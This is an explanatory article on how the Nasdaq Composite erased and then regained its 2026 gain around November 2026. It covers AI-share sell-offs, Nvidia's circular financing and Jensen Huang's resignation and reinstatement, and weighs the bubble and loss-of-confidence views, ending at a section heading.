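# The Nasdaq's Loss of Its 2026 Gain in November 2026

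## What happened to the Nasdaq between October and December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, which newspapers usually call "the Nasdaq", is an index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York. Technology companies dominate it. On 6 October 2026 the index was 18.7% above its last close of 2025. By Friday 20 November it had lost all of that gain, closing at 22,617.73, about 2.7% below its last close of 2025.

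AI shares caused most of the fall. The prices of these shares depend heavily on spending on artificial intelligence. They are the shares of three kinds of company: chipmakers such as Nvidia, companies that build and rent out data centers, and AI laboratories such as Anthropic, which had begun trading only the day before. On Sunday 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta (the owner of Facebook), warned that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field. On Monday the Nasdaq rose by 6.5% and finished back above its 2025 close.

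Investors and commentators disagree about what the fall meant. Some think a bubble in AI shares has begun to deflate. Others think investors lost confidence in a sound boom, and others attribute the fall mainly to politics and interest rates.

### The index and its weighting

The Nasdaq combines the share prices of many companies into one number, weighting each company by its market value, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The index level is the total market value of all the companies divided by a number called the divisor. The exchange adjusts the divisor when companies join or leave so that these changes do not move the index by themselves. If two companies' share prices change by the same percentage and one company is worth a hundred times as much as the other, its effect on the index is a hundred times as large.

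Suppose an index holds three companies, worth $800 billion, $150 billion and $50 billion. Their total value is $1,000 billion, and the divisor is set so that the index starts at 1,000. One day the largest company falls by 10% and the other two each rise by 5%. The companies are now worth $720 billion, $157.5 billion and $52.5 billion, or $930 billion in total, so the index falls 7% to 930 even though two of the three companies rose. A plain average of the three percentage changes would be zero.

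The Nasdaq holds thousands of companies, but a handful are enormous. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) put Nvidia's market value at close to $6 trillion on 6 October. Nvidia and Broadcom, another chipmaker, are so valuable that their moves often decide whether the whole US market rises or falls on a given day, according to the Associated Press report in KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Larger companies count for more in the index, so the ones that lifted it for most of the year could also pull it down while many others were doing fine.

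The gain for the year is the change since the last close of the previous year:

gain for the year = (today's close − last close of 2025) ÷ last close of 2025

The Nasdaq closed 2025 at 23,241.99, a figure derived from the Associated Press's daily tables by subtracting the index's gain for the year from its close. The table in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) has the Nasdaq at 23,585.80, up 343.81 points for the year. The tables for 23 January and 19 November give the same result. At its record close of 27,599.79 on 6 October, the index was up 4,357.80 points, or 18.7%, for the year.

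A drop of 15.8% from the October record was enough to return the Nasdaq to its level at the start of the year. The percentage drop was smaller than the percentage gain it erased because it was measured from a higher level.

### From the October record to December

On the day of the record, investors were optimistic about AI demand, and US government bond yields had fallen slightly from their highest levels in decades. There was already some unease about how few companies were driving the market's gains. Xinhua quoted Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS, who kept a "strong conviction in the AI growth story" but said the rally had narrowed to fewer stocks.

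The Nasdaq fell in steps, with recoveries in between. On 22 October it lost 2.6% in what ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called the latest shudder for AI stocks. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, it fell about 5%. Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026) reported that loss and tied the selling to the Democrats' victories and what they might mean for data centers. The fall left the Nasdaq at least 10% below its October record, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The index then recovered some ground, and on Friday 13 November it closed at 25,136.27, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). It fell that day on bad news about Nvidia but still finished the week higher, as Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But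 Ends the Week Up* noted.

A week before the Nasdaq lost its gain for the year, it was still up about 8%. It fell by less than 3% over the first three days of the following week, and nearly three quarters of that week's loss came on Thursday and Friday. Anthropic made its stock market debut on Thursday 19 November. Buyers welcomed the new shares, but the Nasdaq fell by 2.3% that day, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributed the losses to worries that the AI boom might be over.

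On Friday the selling got worse. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The chipmakers AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10%. Companies further from the chip business also fell, including the optical products company Corning and the energy provider Bloom Energy, according to Associated Press' *Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026). It also lists some that rose, including General Mills, the maker of Cheerios, which gained 3.7%.

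The Nasdaq rose more on Monday than it had fallen on Friday, in both points and percent, and closed above Thursday's level. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026) reports a gain of 1,471.83 points for the Nasdaq and 9% for technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The surprise return of Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, prompted the rebound. AI shares slipped again on Tuesday and Wednesday, US markets were closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving, and stocks rallied broadly on Friday.

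The recovery continued into December. On Thursday 3 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,773.02, up 6.6% for the year. It fell 2.4% on Friday 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked that fall to reports that revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had barely grown in two months, and to Nvidia, which looked likely to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report. The 4 December close is the latest as of this writing.

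| Date (2026) | Close | On the day | For the year | What moved the market | Source of the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,599.79 | +0.4% | +18.7% | Optimism about AI demand; slightly lower bond yields | Xinhua |
| 5 November | below 24,840 | about −5% | below +6.9% | AI sell-off after the midterm elections | KIRO 7 |
| 13 November | 25,136.27 | −0.9% | +8.2% | Bad news about Nvidia | Xinhua |
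| 19 November | 23,879.20 | −2.3% | +2.7% | AI shares fall despite Anthropic's debut | ABC News |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | −5.3% | −2.7% | Reports of a regulator's look at Nvidia's accounting | Associated Press |
| 23 November | 24,089.56 | +6.5% | +3.6% | Huang returns to Nvidia | Xinhua |
| 24 November | 23,733.53 | −1.5% | +2.1% | AI shares retreat | ABC News |
| 25 November | 23,585.80 | −0.6% | +1.5% | Early plunge over AI spending, inflation and tariffs, mostly recovered | ABC News |
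| 27 November | 24,129.50 | +2.3% | +3.8% | Technology leads a broad rally | KSL |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | −2.4% | +4.1% | Reports of flat OpenAI revenue; Nvidia's late filing | Xinhua |

The yearly figures are all measured from the 2025 close of 23,241.99. The entries for 5 November are upper limits because the index had fallen at least 10% from its record. The 24 November close is Wednesday's close plus Wednesday's loss of 147.73 points.

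### Checking the claim that the gain was gone

The Nasdaq closed without a gain for 2026 on only one day in that period, Friday 20 November. It was still up for the year at Thursday's close and was up again at Monday's.

The Nasdaq closed 637 points above its end-of-2025 level on Thursday and 624 points below it on Friday. Crossing that level has no particular effect on companies or their shareholders, so it deserves little weight. The distance from the October record is a better measure of what investors went through. Someone who had bought the whole index at the end of 2025 was down 2.7% on 20 November, while someone who had bought on 6 October was down 18.1%.

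The Nasdaq fell below its 2025 close again for part of Wednesday 25 November, after Monday's recovery, but the table of closes does not show this because the index recovered before the end of the day. It fell by as much as 4.6% during the morning, according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Plunges 4.6% Before Dramatic Rebound* (2026). A fall of only 2.1% from Tuesday's close of 23,733.53 was enough to wipe out the gain for the year. A fall of 4.6% puts the index at about 22,642, some 2.6% below its 2025 close and within a few dozen points of the previous Friday's close. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) has the index down 3.79% at 11:28 in the morning, New York time, or at about 22,834. By shortly after three in the afternoon, the loss on the day had shrunk to 0.8%, and the index was again up for the year.

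The Nasdaq wiped out its 2026 gain in November, but 20 November may not have been the first time the index was negative for the year. Neither Associated Press nor Xinhua described it as the first. On 23 January the index stood at 23,501.24, up just 1.1% for the year, according to Associated Press (2026), so a single poor day could have erased the gain. Establishing whether the index had already been negative before 20 November would require the closes for the intervening months.

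Of the four indexes in the Associated Press's daily tables, only the Nasdaq lost its gain for the year. The S&P 500 had ended 2025 at 6,845.50 and was up 14.2% at its own record, also on 6 October. On 20 November it closed at 6,910.39, still up 0.9% for the year. At its low on the morning of 25 November, when it was down 3.2% on the day, it would still have been about 1.8% ahead. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies and depends less on technology, ended 20 November only 84 points, or 0.2%, above its 2025 close. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, was still up 4%.

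People often call the Nasdaq-100 "the Nasdaq" too, but its gains for the year differ from the Composite's. It contains about 100 large non-financial companies from the same exchange. It closed at 31,224.47 on 6 October, according to *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) from the German news agency dpa-AFX. It ended November at 27,065.43, up about 7.2% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). These numbers imply a 2025 close of around 25,250 and a gain of nearly 24% at the record, about five percentage points more than the Composite's.

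Despite that larger cushion, the Nasdaq-100 also appears to have been briefly down for 2026 on the morning of 25 November. Reuters reported that the index was briefly 20% below its record close that morning. Twenty percent below 31,224.47 is about 24,980, roughly 1% under the implied level at the end of 2025. EconoTimes gives a somewhat higher October peak of 31,361, which may be a high during trading, but using it does not change the result. The exact margin is uncertain because the calculation uses a rounded yearly gain from a brief market report.

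### How severe the fall was

A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. The Nasdaq entered one on 5 November, when it fell below 24,839.81, 10% below its October record. KIRO 7 reported the correction the same day. By 13 November the index had recovered to 8.9% below its record, but it then fell below 24,839.81 again. The S&P 500 and the Dow did not enter corrections until 20 November. The S&P 500 had last been in a correction in March 2025, during President Trump's trade war, according to the Associated Press.

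The Nasdaq did not enter a bear market, usually defined as a fall of 20% or more. Its lowest close was 18.1% below the record, 538 points above that threshold. On 4 December it was 12.4% below the record.

The Nasdaq fell from 25,136.27 to 22,617.73 in the week of 16 to 20 November, a loss of 2,518.54 points, or 10.02%. Xinhua and the CNN report in KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year* both call this the worst week since early April 2025, when tariffs were shaking the markets. Associated Press compares the week with those since March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was closing down much of the world economy, and says the loss was "just shy of" the worst since then. The reports are consistent, because the week in early April 2025 also came after March 2020 and was slightly worse.

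CNN and Xinhua disagree about the Dow, which lost 8.0% that week. CNN reported that it was the Dow's worst week since March 2020, while Xinhua reported that it was the worst since April 2025 for all three indexes. Anyone who describes it as the Nasdaq's "worst week since March 2020" may be repeating a claim about the Dow.

Another measure of the strain is the VIX, which traders call Wall Street's fear gauge. It uses the prices of S&P 500 options to measure how much volatility the options market expects over the next 30 days, expressed as an annualized percentage. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price up to or on a certain date. As with insurance, people pay more for options when they expect bigger swings. VIX readings above 20 generally go with heightened uncertainty.

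During the week of the fall, the VIX rose from 19.3 the previous Friday to 38.50, its highest level in 19 months, according to KSL. Dividing the VIX by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year, gives the typical daily move in the S&P 500 implied by options prices. That move is about 1.2% at 19.3 and about 2.4% at 38.50. The actual moves were bigger, at 3.7% down on Friday and 4.7% up on Monday.

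As Monday's move showed, the VIX does not indicate whether stocks will rise or fall. A high reading means that traders expect large swings and are willing to pay for protection. The VIX is also based on the S&P 500, so it does not directly measure volatility in the Nasdaq, whose swings were larger in both directions.

David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, told CNN on the day of the fall that corrections are inevitable and compared this one to "a mild cold" that should pass in a week or two. Two weeks later the Nasdaq was 6.9% above its November low but had recovered less than a third of what it had lost since October.

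### The order of events

Wang's warning about superintelligence cannot have caused the Nasdaq's fall, although many readers learned of the two together. The index closed below its 2025 level on Friday 20 November, and Wang posted the warning on Sunday 22 November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Fortune). The earliest the post could have affected the market was Monday, when the Nasdaq rose strongly, and the return of Nvidia's chief executive is a much more obvious reason for that rise. Wang was writing about a new mathematical proof made with the help of AI, not about share prices.

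Fortune's own presentation may have added to the confusion. It published the article on Monday at 4:35 p.m., half an hour after trading ended, when the Nasdaq was up 3.6% for the year. In the headline at the top of the page, Wang warns that humanity may lose control "as the AI bubble refuses to pop". The headline in the page's metadata, which search engines and social networks typically display, says the warning came in "the same week the Nasdaq wiped out its entire 2026 gain". Readers could get opposite impressions of the market depending on where they saw the link. Lichtenberg's text describes a bubble that seemed to have burst over the weekend and then "controversially reinflated".

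## The view that an AI bubble is deflating

In *The AI Bubble*, published early on Monday 23 November before trading resumed, the economist Dean Baker (2026) called the previous week's fall "a good start". Baker, who works at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, had long predicted a collapse in AI shares and hoped it had begun.

A bubble exists when share prices are so high that no plausible stream of future profits supports them. Shareholders own a company's future profits, and a dollar of profit ten years away is worth less to them than a dollar now. In the simplest case, a company pays out all its profits, the profits grow at a steady rate *g* forever, and investors want a yearly return of *r*. The fair price is then:

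price ÷ next year's profit = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Investors who want an 8% return and expect long-run growth of 4% should pay 25 times next year's profit. If they expect growth of 3.1% instead, they should pay about 20.4 times, or 18% less. The Nasdaq fell by 18.1% between 6 October and 20 November, so a fairly small change in expected growth could justify the whole fall. The size of the fall therefore can't show that there was a bubble. Anyone claiming there was one has to argue that October's prices required profits nobody should have expected.

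### Recognizing a bubble before it bursts

One way to do this is to start from the price and work out the profits it requires. In a column on Nvidia, Baker considers investors who hope to earn 15% or 20% a year on the shares, which would multiply their money by four or six in ten years. He calculates that for Nvidia's profits to keep up, they would need to reach 25% or 30% of all corporate earnings in 2036, which he calls "pretty far-fetched". The result depends heavily on the assumed return, and investors content with much less than 15% could pay the same price without expecting such extreme profit growth.

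The asset manager GMO identifies bubbles with a statistical rule that needs no profit forecast. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, after inflation. If prices followed a bell curve around the trend, they would be that high only about 2% of the time. GMO has studied more than 300 such episodes. In a few, such as oil after 1970, the world really had changed, so the rule sometimes gives false alarms.

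The view is also a poor guide to timing. Grantham wrote in January 2026 that the US market had already been in bubble territory for a long time, and the Nasdaq then climbed to its October record. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble Monitor*, accepts that nobody can know when a bubble will collapse, and notes that nobody has identified an event that burst the 1990s technology bubble. This makes the view hard to refute, because its holders don't need a particular piece of bad news to explain November's fall and can treat every year without a crash as a delay.

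### Why Baker welcomes the fall

Baker thinks a bubble sends money to the wrong places, as central planners did when they poured it into antiquated factories. The longer it lasts, he argues, the more money companies waste and the more people come to depend on wealth that will disappear. He would have preferred a collapse a year earlier, but thinks one now is much better than one a year from now. He acknowledges that a collapse hurts retirement savers and pension funds, which own many of these shares.

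Economists usually estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, according to Baker (2026) in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*. A crash that destroyed $30 trillion to $40 trillion would therefore reduce consumption by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. Companies on the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion in the week to 20 November, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, a Newsweek analysis. By the same rule, that loss would cut spending by about $120 billion a year if it lasted, but the companies had regained much of it by Monday evening.

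These are reasons to prefer an early burst only if there is a bubble. If October's prices were reasonable, a fall makes it harder for good companies to raise money and saves nobody from a later crash.

Some professional investors share Baker's diagnosis. Ben Inker, GMO's head of asset allocation, called the AI boom an "easy bubble" when speaking to excessreturnspod in *Some Bubbles Are Easy*. He meant that investors can avoid the danger and still hold a sensible portfolio if no crash comes. In GMO's letter for the third quarter of 2026, *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break* (Inker and Pease, 2026) suggests that a growing supply of shares could end the boom even while demand for AI stays strong. Investors need money to buy large amounts of new stock, and one way to raise it is to sell shares they already own. Anthropic's stock market listing, the largest ever, came the day before the Nasdaq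 lost its gain for the year.

The technology fund manager Dan Niles sold Nvidia shares during a rally, when Nvidia was his largest holding, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Market Outlook* (2026). The sale is weaker evidence that he saw a bubble, because managers often trim a large holding after its price jumps.

### Valuations in October

Investors often judge prices by the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, a company's share price divided by its profit per share. A "forward" P/E uses the profit analysts forecast for the next year.

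On 2 November Baker valued the US stock market at around $80 trillion and estimated that a return to its historic average price-to-earnings ratio would wipe out around $40 trillion. By that estimate, shares cost about twice as much per dollar of profit as they usually had. In an earlier piece, *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good*, Baker judged the ratios to be roughly those of the late 1990s.

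The market was also very concentrated. Baker valued AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion, or nearly a third of all US stock wealth. If their shares halved and all other shares held steady, the whole market would lose about 16%.

Nvidia alone was worth close to $6 trillion on the day of the record. Its latest quarterly revenue at that point was $96.2 billion, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Revolving Finance Risk* (2026). At that rate, annual sales would be about $385 billion, so investors were paying nearly 16 times annual sales, before subtracting any costs. But revenue had more than doubled in a year. Another doubling would cut the ratio to 8 at the same share price, so the high ratio isn't absurd unless growth is about to slow sharply.

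The fall in valuations during 2026 counts against the bubble view. Analysts' forecasts of profits for the S&P 500 rose 31% between the start of the year and 21 October, while the index rose 13.3%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026), which cites the investment adviser Yardeni Research. Investors were therefore paying 13.5% less for each dollar of expected profit (the forward P/E) near the October record than in January. If enthusiasm alone had driven prices up, that ratio would probably have risen.

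Believers in a bubble can reply that the profits are too high to last. Inker describes "earnings bubbles", in which a boom inflates profits along with prices, making the P/E look reasonable. There are two main reasons to suspect this of AI companies, one of which concerns accounting.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the US housing collapse, thinks the big technology companies understate what their chips cost them. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang*, gives the example of a company that buys $10 billion of processors. Spreading the cost over three years instead of six raises the reported yearly cost from about $1.67 billion to $3.33 billion and lowers reported profit by $1.67 billion, even though the business hasn't changed.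 Burry estimates that companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Duprey notes that long schedules aren't automatically improper, since old chips can still do useful work after better ones arrive. Burry's estimate depends on his assumption about how long chips stay useful.

### Circular financing

The other reason is that chipmakers' profits depend on customers who lose money. Many of the AI companies that buy Nvidia's chips, including Anthropic, are unprofitable and burning through cash, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026). Nvidia has helped such companies pay for its chips through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or buys services from its own customers.

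Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, even though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. It also owns a stake in the AI company, but it has $3 billion less cash, because it got its $10 billion back and spent $3 billion making the chips.

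An investor who sees only the revenue may mistake it for outside demand. In October, investors were paying 16 times annual sales for Nvidia. At that multiple, an extra $10 billion of yearly revenue would add about $160 billion to its market value.

This can still turn out well if the AI company uses the chips to win paying customers. Its shares then gain value, and it can buy the next batch of chips with its own money. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses both its $10 billion investment and next year's orders.

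Nvidia has also agreed to buy computing capacity from its own customers. In the example, the chipmaker could instead promise to rent $10 billion of computing over five years. The customer borrows against that promise and buys $10 billion of chips immediately. The chipmaker reports all $10 billion of revenue this year but pays only $2 billion a year in rent. US accounting rules allow this only if the chipmaker gets a separate service at a fair price. Otherwise it must subtract the payments from its revenue. The accounting therefore depends heavily on whether the chipmaker needs the computing. Condon reported that Nvidia itself has warned that it may have no use for "all the capacity we are committed to purchase".

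AsiaAI.FYI reported in August that Nvidia had given $105 billion in guarantees for its partners, more than its revenue for the quarter, including substantial support for OpenAI's data centers. *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes these as residual value guarantees, which end when the partner obtains a credit rating. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia must pay the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount. This is most likely when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips.

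Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a much larger figure of $530 billion. Some of this is ordinary buying from suppliers rather than circular financing. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, mainly because it had agreed to buy memory chips. These commitments are still a large bet on future demand. According to *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (Colliander, 2026), Nvidia's commitments had grown fortyfold in three years, and the company's auditor had flagged them in January.

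None of these figures shows how much of Nvidia's revenue came from money that Nvidia had supplied. The company's next detailed quarterly report may help answer this, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reported that Nvidia missed the filing deadline after finding "material weaknesses" in its financial controls.

### The comparison with 2000 to 2002

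People who expect a crash are usually thinking of the end of the dot-com boom, when the Nasdaq lost almost 80% of its value and the S&P 500 lost about half. The 2026 decline has so far been much smaller.

| | From March 2000 | From October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record close | 5,048.62 (10 March 2000) | 27,599.79 (6 October 2026) |
| Worst week in the first two months | −25.3% | −10.0% |
| Early low | −34% after five weeks | −18.1% after six and a half weeks |
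| Lowest close | 1,114.11 (9 October 2002) | 22,617.73 (20 November), so far |
| Total fall | 77.9% over 31 months | 18.1%, so far |

A fall as large as the one that ended in 2002 would take the Nasdaq from its October record to about 6,100.

The rebound of 23 November is weak evidence that the fall is over, because the Nasdaq had several bigger rebounds during the decline that began in 2000. It rose 35% between late May and mid-July 2000, 14% in a single day on 3 January 2001, and 45% between September 2001 and January 2002. On 17 July 2000 the index was only 15% below its record, but it then fell another 74%. On 4 December 2026 it was 12.4% below its record.

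Most sharp falls, however, don't lead to a crash like the one that began in 2000. The Nasdaq also fell steeply in early April 2025, during the tariff turmoil, and later set new records.

### Real profits and early warnings

The largest AI companies are very profitable, which is the most obvious difference from 2000. Many of the internet companies that collapsed then had hardly any revenue, while Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion three days before the Nasdaq lost its gain for the year. Croucher notes that the European Central Bank, though worried about the debt behind the boom, concedes that the earnings of the largest cloud companies have broadly kept pace with expectations.

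This is a good reply to the claim that the whole industry is worthless, but few serious critics make that claim. The investment firm GQG Partners, in Morningstar's *GQG*, argued that "strong chip orders do not disprove a bubble" and may be the strongest sign of one, because bubbles often involve real near-term demand. Nvidia's current sales don't show whether its customers will earn enough from the chips to keep buying them. That question is harder to answer and depends on AI revenue.

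Another objection is that people had been warning of a bubble for years while prices rose, as GQG's record illustrates. The firm began moving away from AI shares in late 2024. Its chief investment officer, Rajiv Jain, told Morningstar that in a bubble "you're either early or late", and that the losses from being late are "horrendous". GQG's funds lagged behind their rivals, and clients withdrew $36 billion from mid-2025 onward, according to 金融界's *旗下基金遭遇360亿美元资金流出后 AI空头Jain“投降”* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

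Jain began buying technology shares in July 2026, citing better valuations and stronger demand for computing. By September, technology companies such as the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung made up 28% of GQG's main international fund, up from 5.4% in July. Little more than a month later, investors around the world dumped AI shares, and Asia's chipmakers were hit hardest, according to *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). Jain's early bet against AI shares had hurt him, and he then bought shortly before the fall. His experience shows why so few fund managers can keep betting against a bubble for long, though not whether he was right that there was one.

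The earlier false alarms still count against the bubble view, since anyone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right. The view would be stronger if analysts cut their profit forecasts over the coming year and share prices stayed low, because October's prices would then look too high. If profits keep growing as forecast and prices recover, November will look more like April 2025. Yardeni's note is titled "Air Coming Out Of AI Bubble", but he calls the backlash against AI "a speed bump, not a roadblock" and expects something closer to a recovery.

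### A judgment on the financing

Croucher takes a middle position in Newsweek. He thinks the fall is best understood as "a verdict on how AI is financed", and that AI can thrive even if many of the companies paying for it fail. The industry used to fund its growth from its own profits but now relies increasingly on debt, some of which companies keep off their balance sheets. Investors could reasonably object to that and still be confident in the technology. Croucher hopes they will force companies to be more careful, and notes that Nvidia has promised to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers.

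China's experience gives some reason to judge the technology separately from the shares. Baker pointed out before the November fall that an index of Chinese AI and technology companies had fallen 40% while Chinese AI was taking a growing share of the world market.

The losses of individual companies only partly fit Croucher's view. By 20 November, Oracle had lost 48.1% of its value in 2026, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had lost 44.8%. Baker notes that Oracle has no hugely profitable other business to pay for its data centers, and that its bonds have junk-level yields, meaning lenders see a serious risk of default. But Meta fell 12.6% in the week to 20 November and Google 10.3%, both slightly more than the Nasdaq, even though they have very profitable advertising businesses. If investors had objected only to weak financing, Meta and Google should have fallen less. Baker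 admitted that Google's loss undermined his theory that companies with very profitable other businesses might avoid much harm.

Monday's rebound is also hard to reconcile with a demand for discipline. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% when Jensen Huang, who had arranged many of its circular deals, returned as chief executive. Kathleen Brooks, an analyst at the broker XTB, wrote that his return "suggests more of the same when it comes to circular financing", and added, "The market loves it." Some of the rise was surely relief that Nvidia had a familiar leader again, but investors who had just rejected circular financing would have had little reason to welcome him back. If lenders also come to doubt this financing, companies that depend on debt could run out of money however good their technology is.

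## The view that a sound boom suffered a loss of confidence

Share prices can fall sharply even if nobody lowers their profit forecasts. In the earlier example, a company's profits grow by 4% a year forever. If investors become nervous and want a yearly return of 8.9% instead of 8%, the company's fair price drops by 18%, about as much as the Nasdaq fell.

People who think the AI boom is sound believe, roughly, that customers wanted as much AI computing in November as in October, but a run of bad news made investors demand more reward for the risk of owning AI shares. King Lip, chief strategist at BakerAvenue Wealth Management, spoke of a "crisis of confidence" in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026). Yardeni (2026) wrote in *Tug-of-War* that the fundamentals "didn't warrant the extent" of what he called November's "AI Panic Attack".

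### The case for an ordinary correction

Veiga (2026), in *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, noted that falls of 10% have happened regularly for more than a century, and that market professionals often think of them as a healthy check on euphoria. Ro (2026), in *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*, cited the S&P 500's 14% fall between December 2015 and February 2016. Ro lost money in that fall and wrote about it at the time, but now struggles to recall what caused it. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management made much the same point with his comparison to a mild cold.

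This reassurance relies on hindsight. People forget the falls that ended quickly. The decline that began in March 2000 also reached 10% before eventually reaching 78%.

Forecasts are better evidence because people made them before they knew the outcome. On Saturday 21 November, Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, described the fall as "Another Correction In A Bull Market" and said the market had reached its low. By 1 December the S&P 500 had risen 7.1% from its low. But Jensen Huang unexpectedly returned to Nvidia before the market next opened, so nobody can tell whether prices would have recovered without him.

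Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, underestimated how far prices would fall. On 9 November his team thought the correction was in its final stage and that the S&P 500 might drop to between 7,100 and 7,300, according to MarketWatch's *The market's correction is entering its final phase* (2026). Huang resigned three days later, and the index later closed at 6,910. By the end of the month Wilson was telling clients that the correction was over, according to Ma's *Wall Street’s correction is over* (2026). JPMorgan's strategists also thought the sell-off had improved the balance of opportunity and risk in shares, dpa-AFX reported in *JPMorgan* (2026).

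Ma mentions evidence that doesn't depend on strategists. Corporate insiders, such as executives and directors, bought US shares in November at their fastest pace since May 2025. Insiders often see their companies' orders before investors do. But the figure covers the whole US market, so it may reflect confidence among retailers and banks more than among chipmakers.

Steve Chiavarone, a chief investment officer at the fund manager Federated Hermes, argued that even a modest slowdown in data center construction would help, because companies' cash flows could then catch up with their spending. This is plausible for a company such as Google, which already has a profitable business, but less reassuring for chipmakers, because their sales would slow too.

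Most of these people gain when share prices rise. Asset managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, which gives Kelly, Lip and Chiavarone a reason to keep their clients invested. Morgan Stanley earns fees when companies sell shares, which is easier in a rising market. C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, greeted Huang's return with "All is right in the world again". Condon reported that Cantor helps finance Nvidia's customers. Yardeni sells research to subscribers, so his interest is less direct.

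Lip's interest in rising prices doesn't make him wrong. James St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, has the same interest, yet he warned of more selling.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang co-founded Nvidia and had led it throughout the AI boom. In early November he admitted to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who US authorities think might have been a spy, according to The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Return*. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was one (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. The department is criminally investigating Megaspeed over possible violations of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced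 chips abroad.

Nvidia's board opened its own investigation but said it still had confidence in Huang. Late on 11 November, reports emerged of another alleged affair, with an employee who reported to him. Huang resigned the next day. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*.

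A petition for Huang's return began circulating the day after he resigned. Nvidia employees, investors and Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, signed it. President Trump said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang came back. Huang then wrote on social media that he had made "serious mistakes" but would be honored to return, and the board turned him down.

On Friday 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. They had lost a third of their value since 9 November, according to Condon.

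Trump spent the weekend lobbying for Huang. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* that Vice President JD Vance also pressed the board. Accounts differ on how directly Trump was involved. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the president "dialed in". Trump declined to say whether he had called into the board meeting, but told CNBC, "Basically, I was represented at the board." Asked whether the falling market had influenced him, he answered "probably so", though he gave more weight to the long-term benefit of having Huang in charge.

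The board reinstated Huang on the morning of Monday 23 November, saying that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had convinced it that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but neither statement ended the investigations.

Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher and closed up 31.5%. The company gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, the largest one-day gain on record for any company, according to Xinhua's *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). This was still well short of its earlier fall from the peak, which Bomey (2026) put at more than $2.5 trillion in *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated*.

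### Why one executive mattered so much

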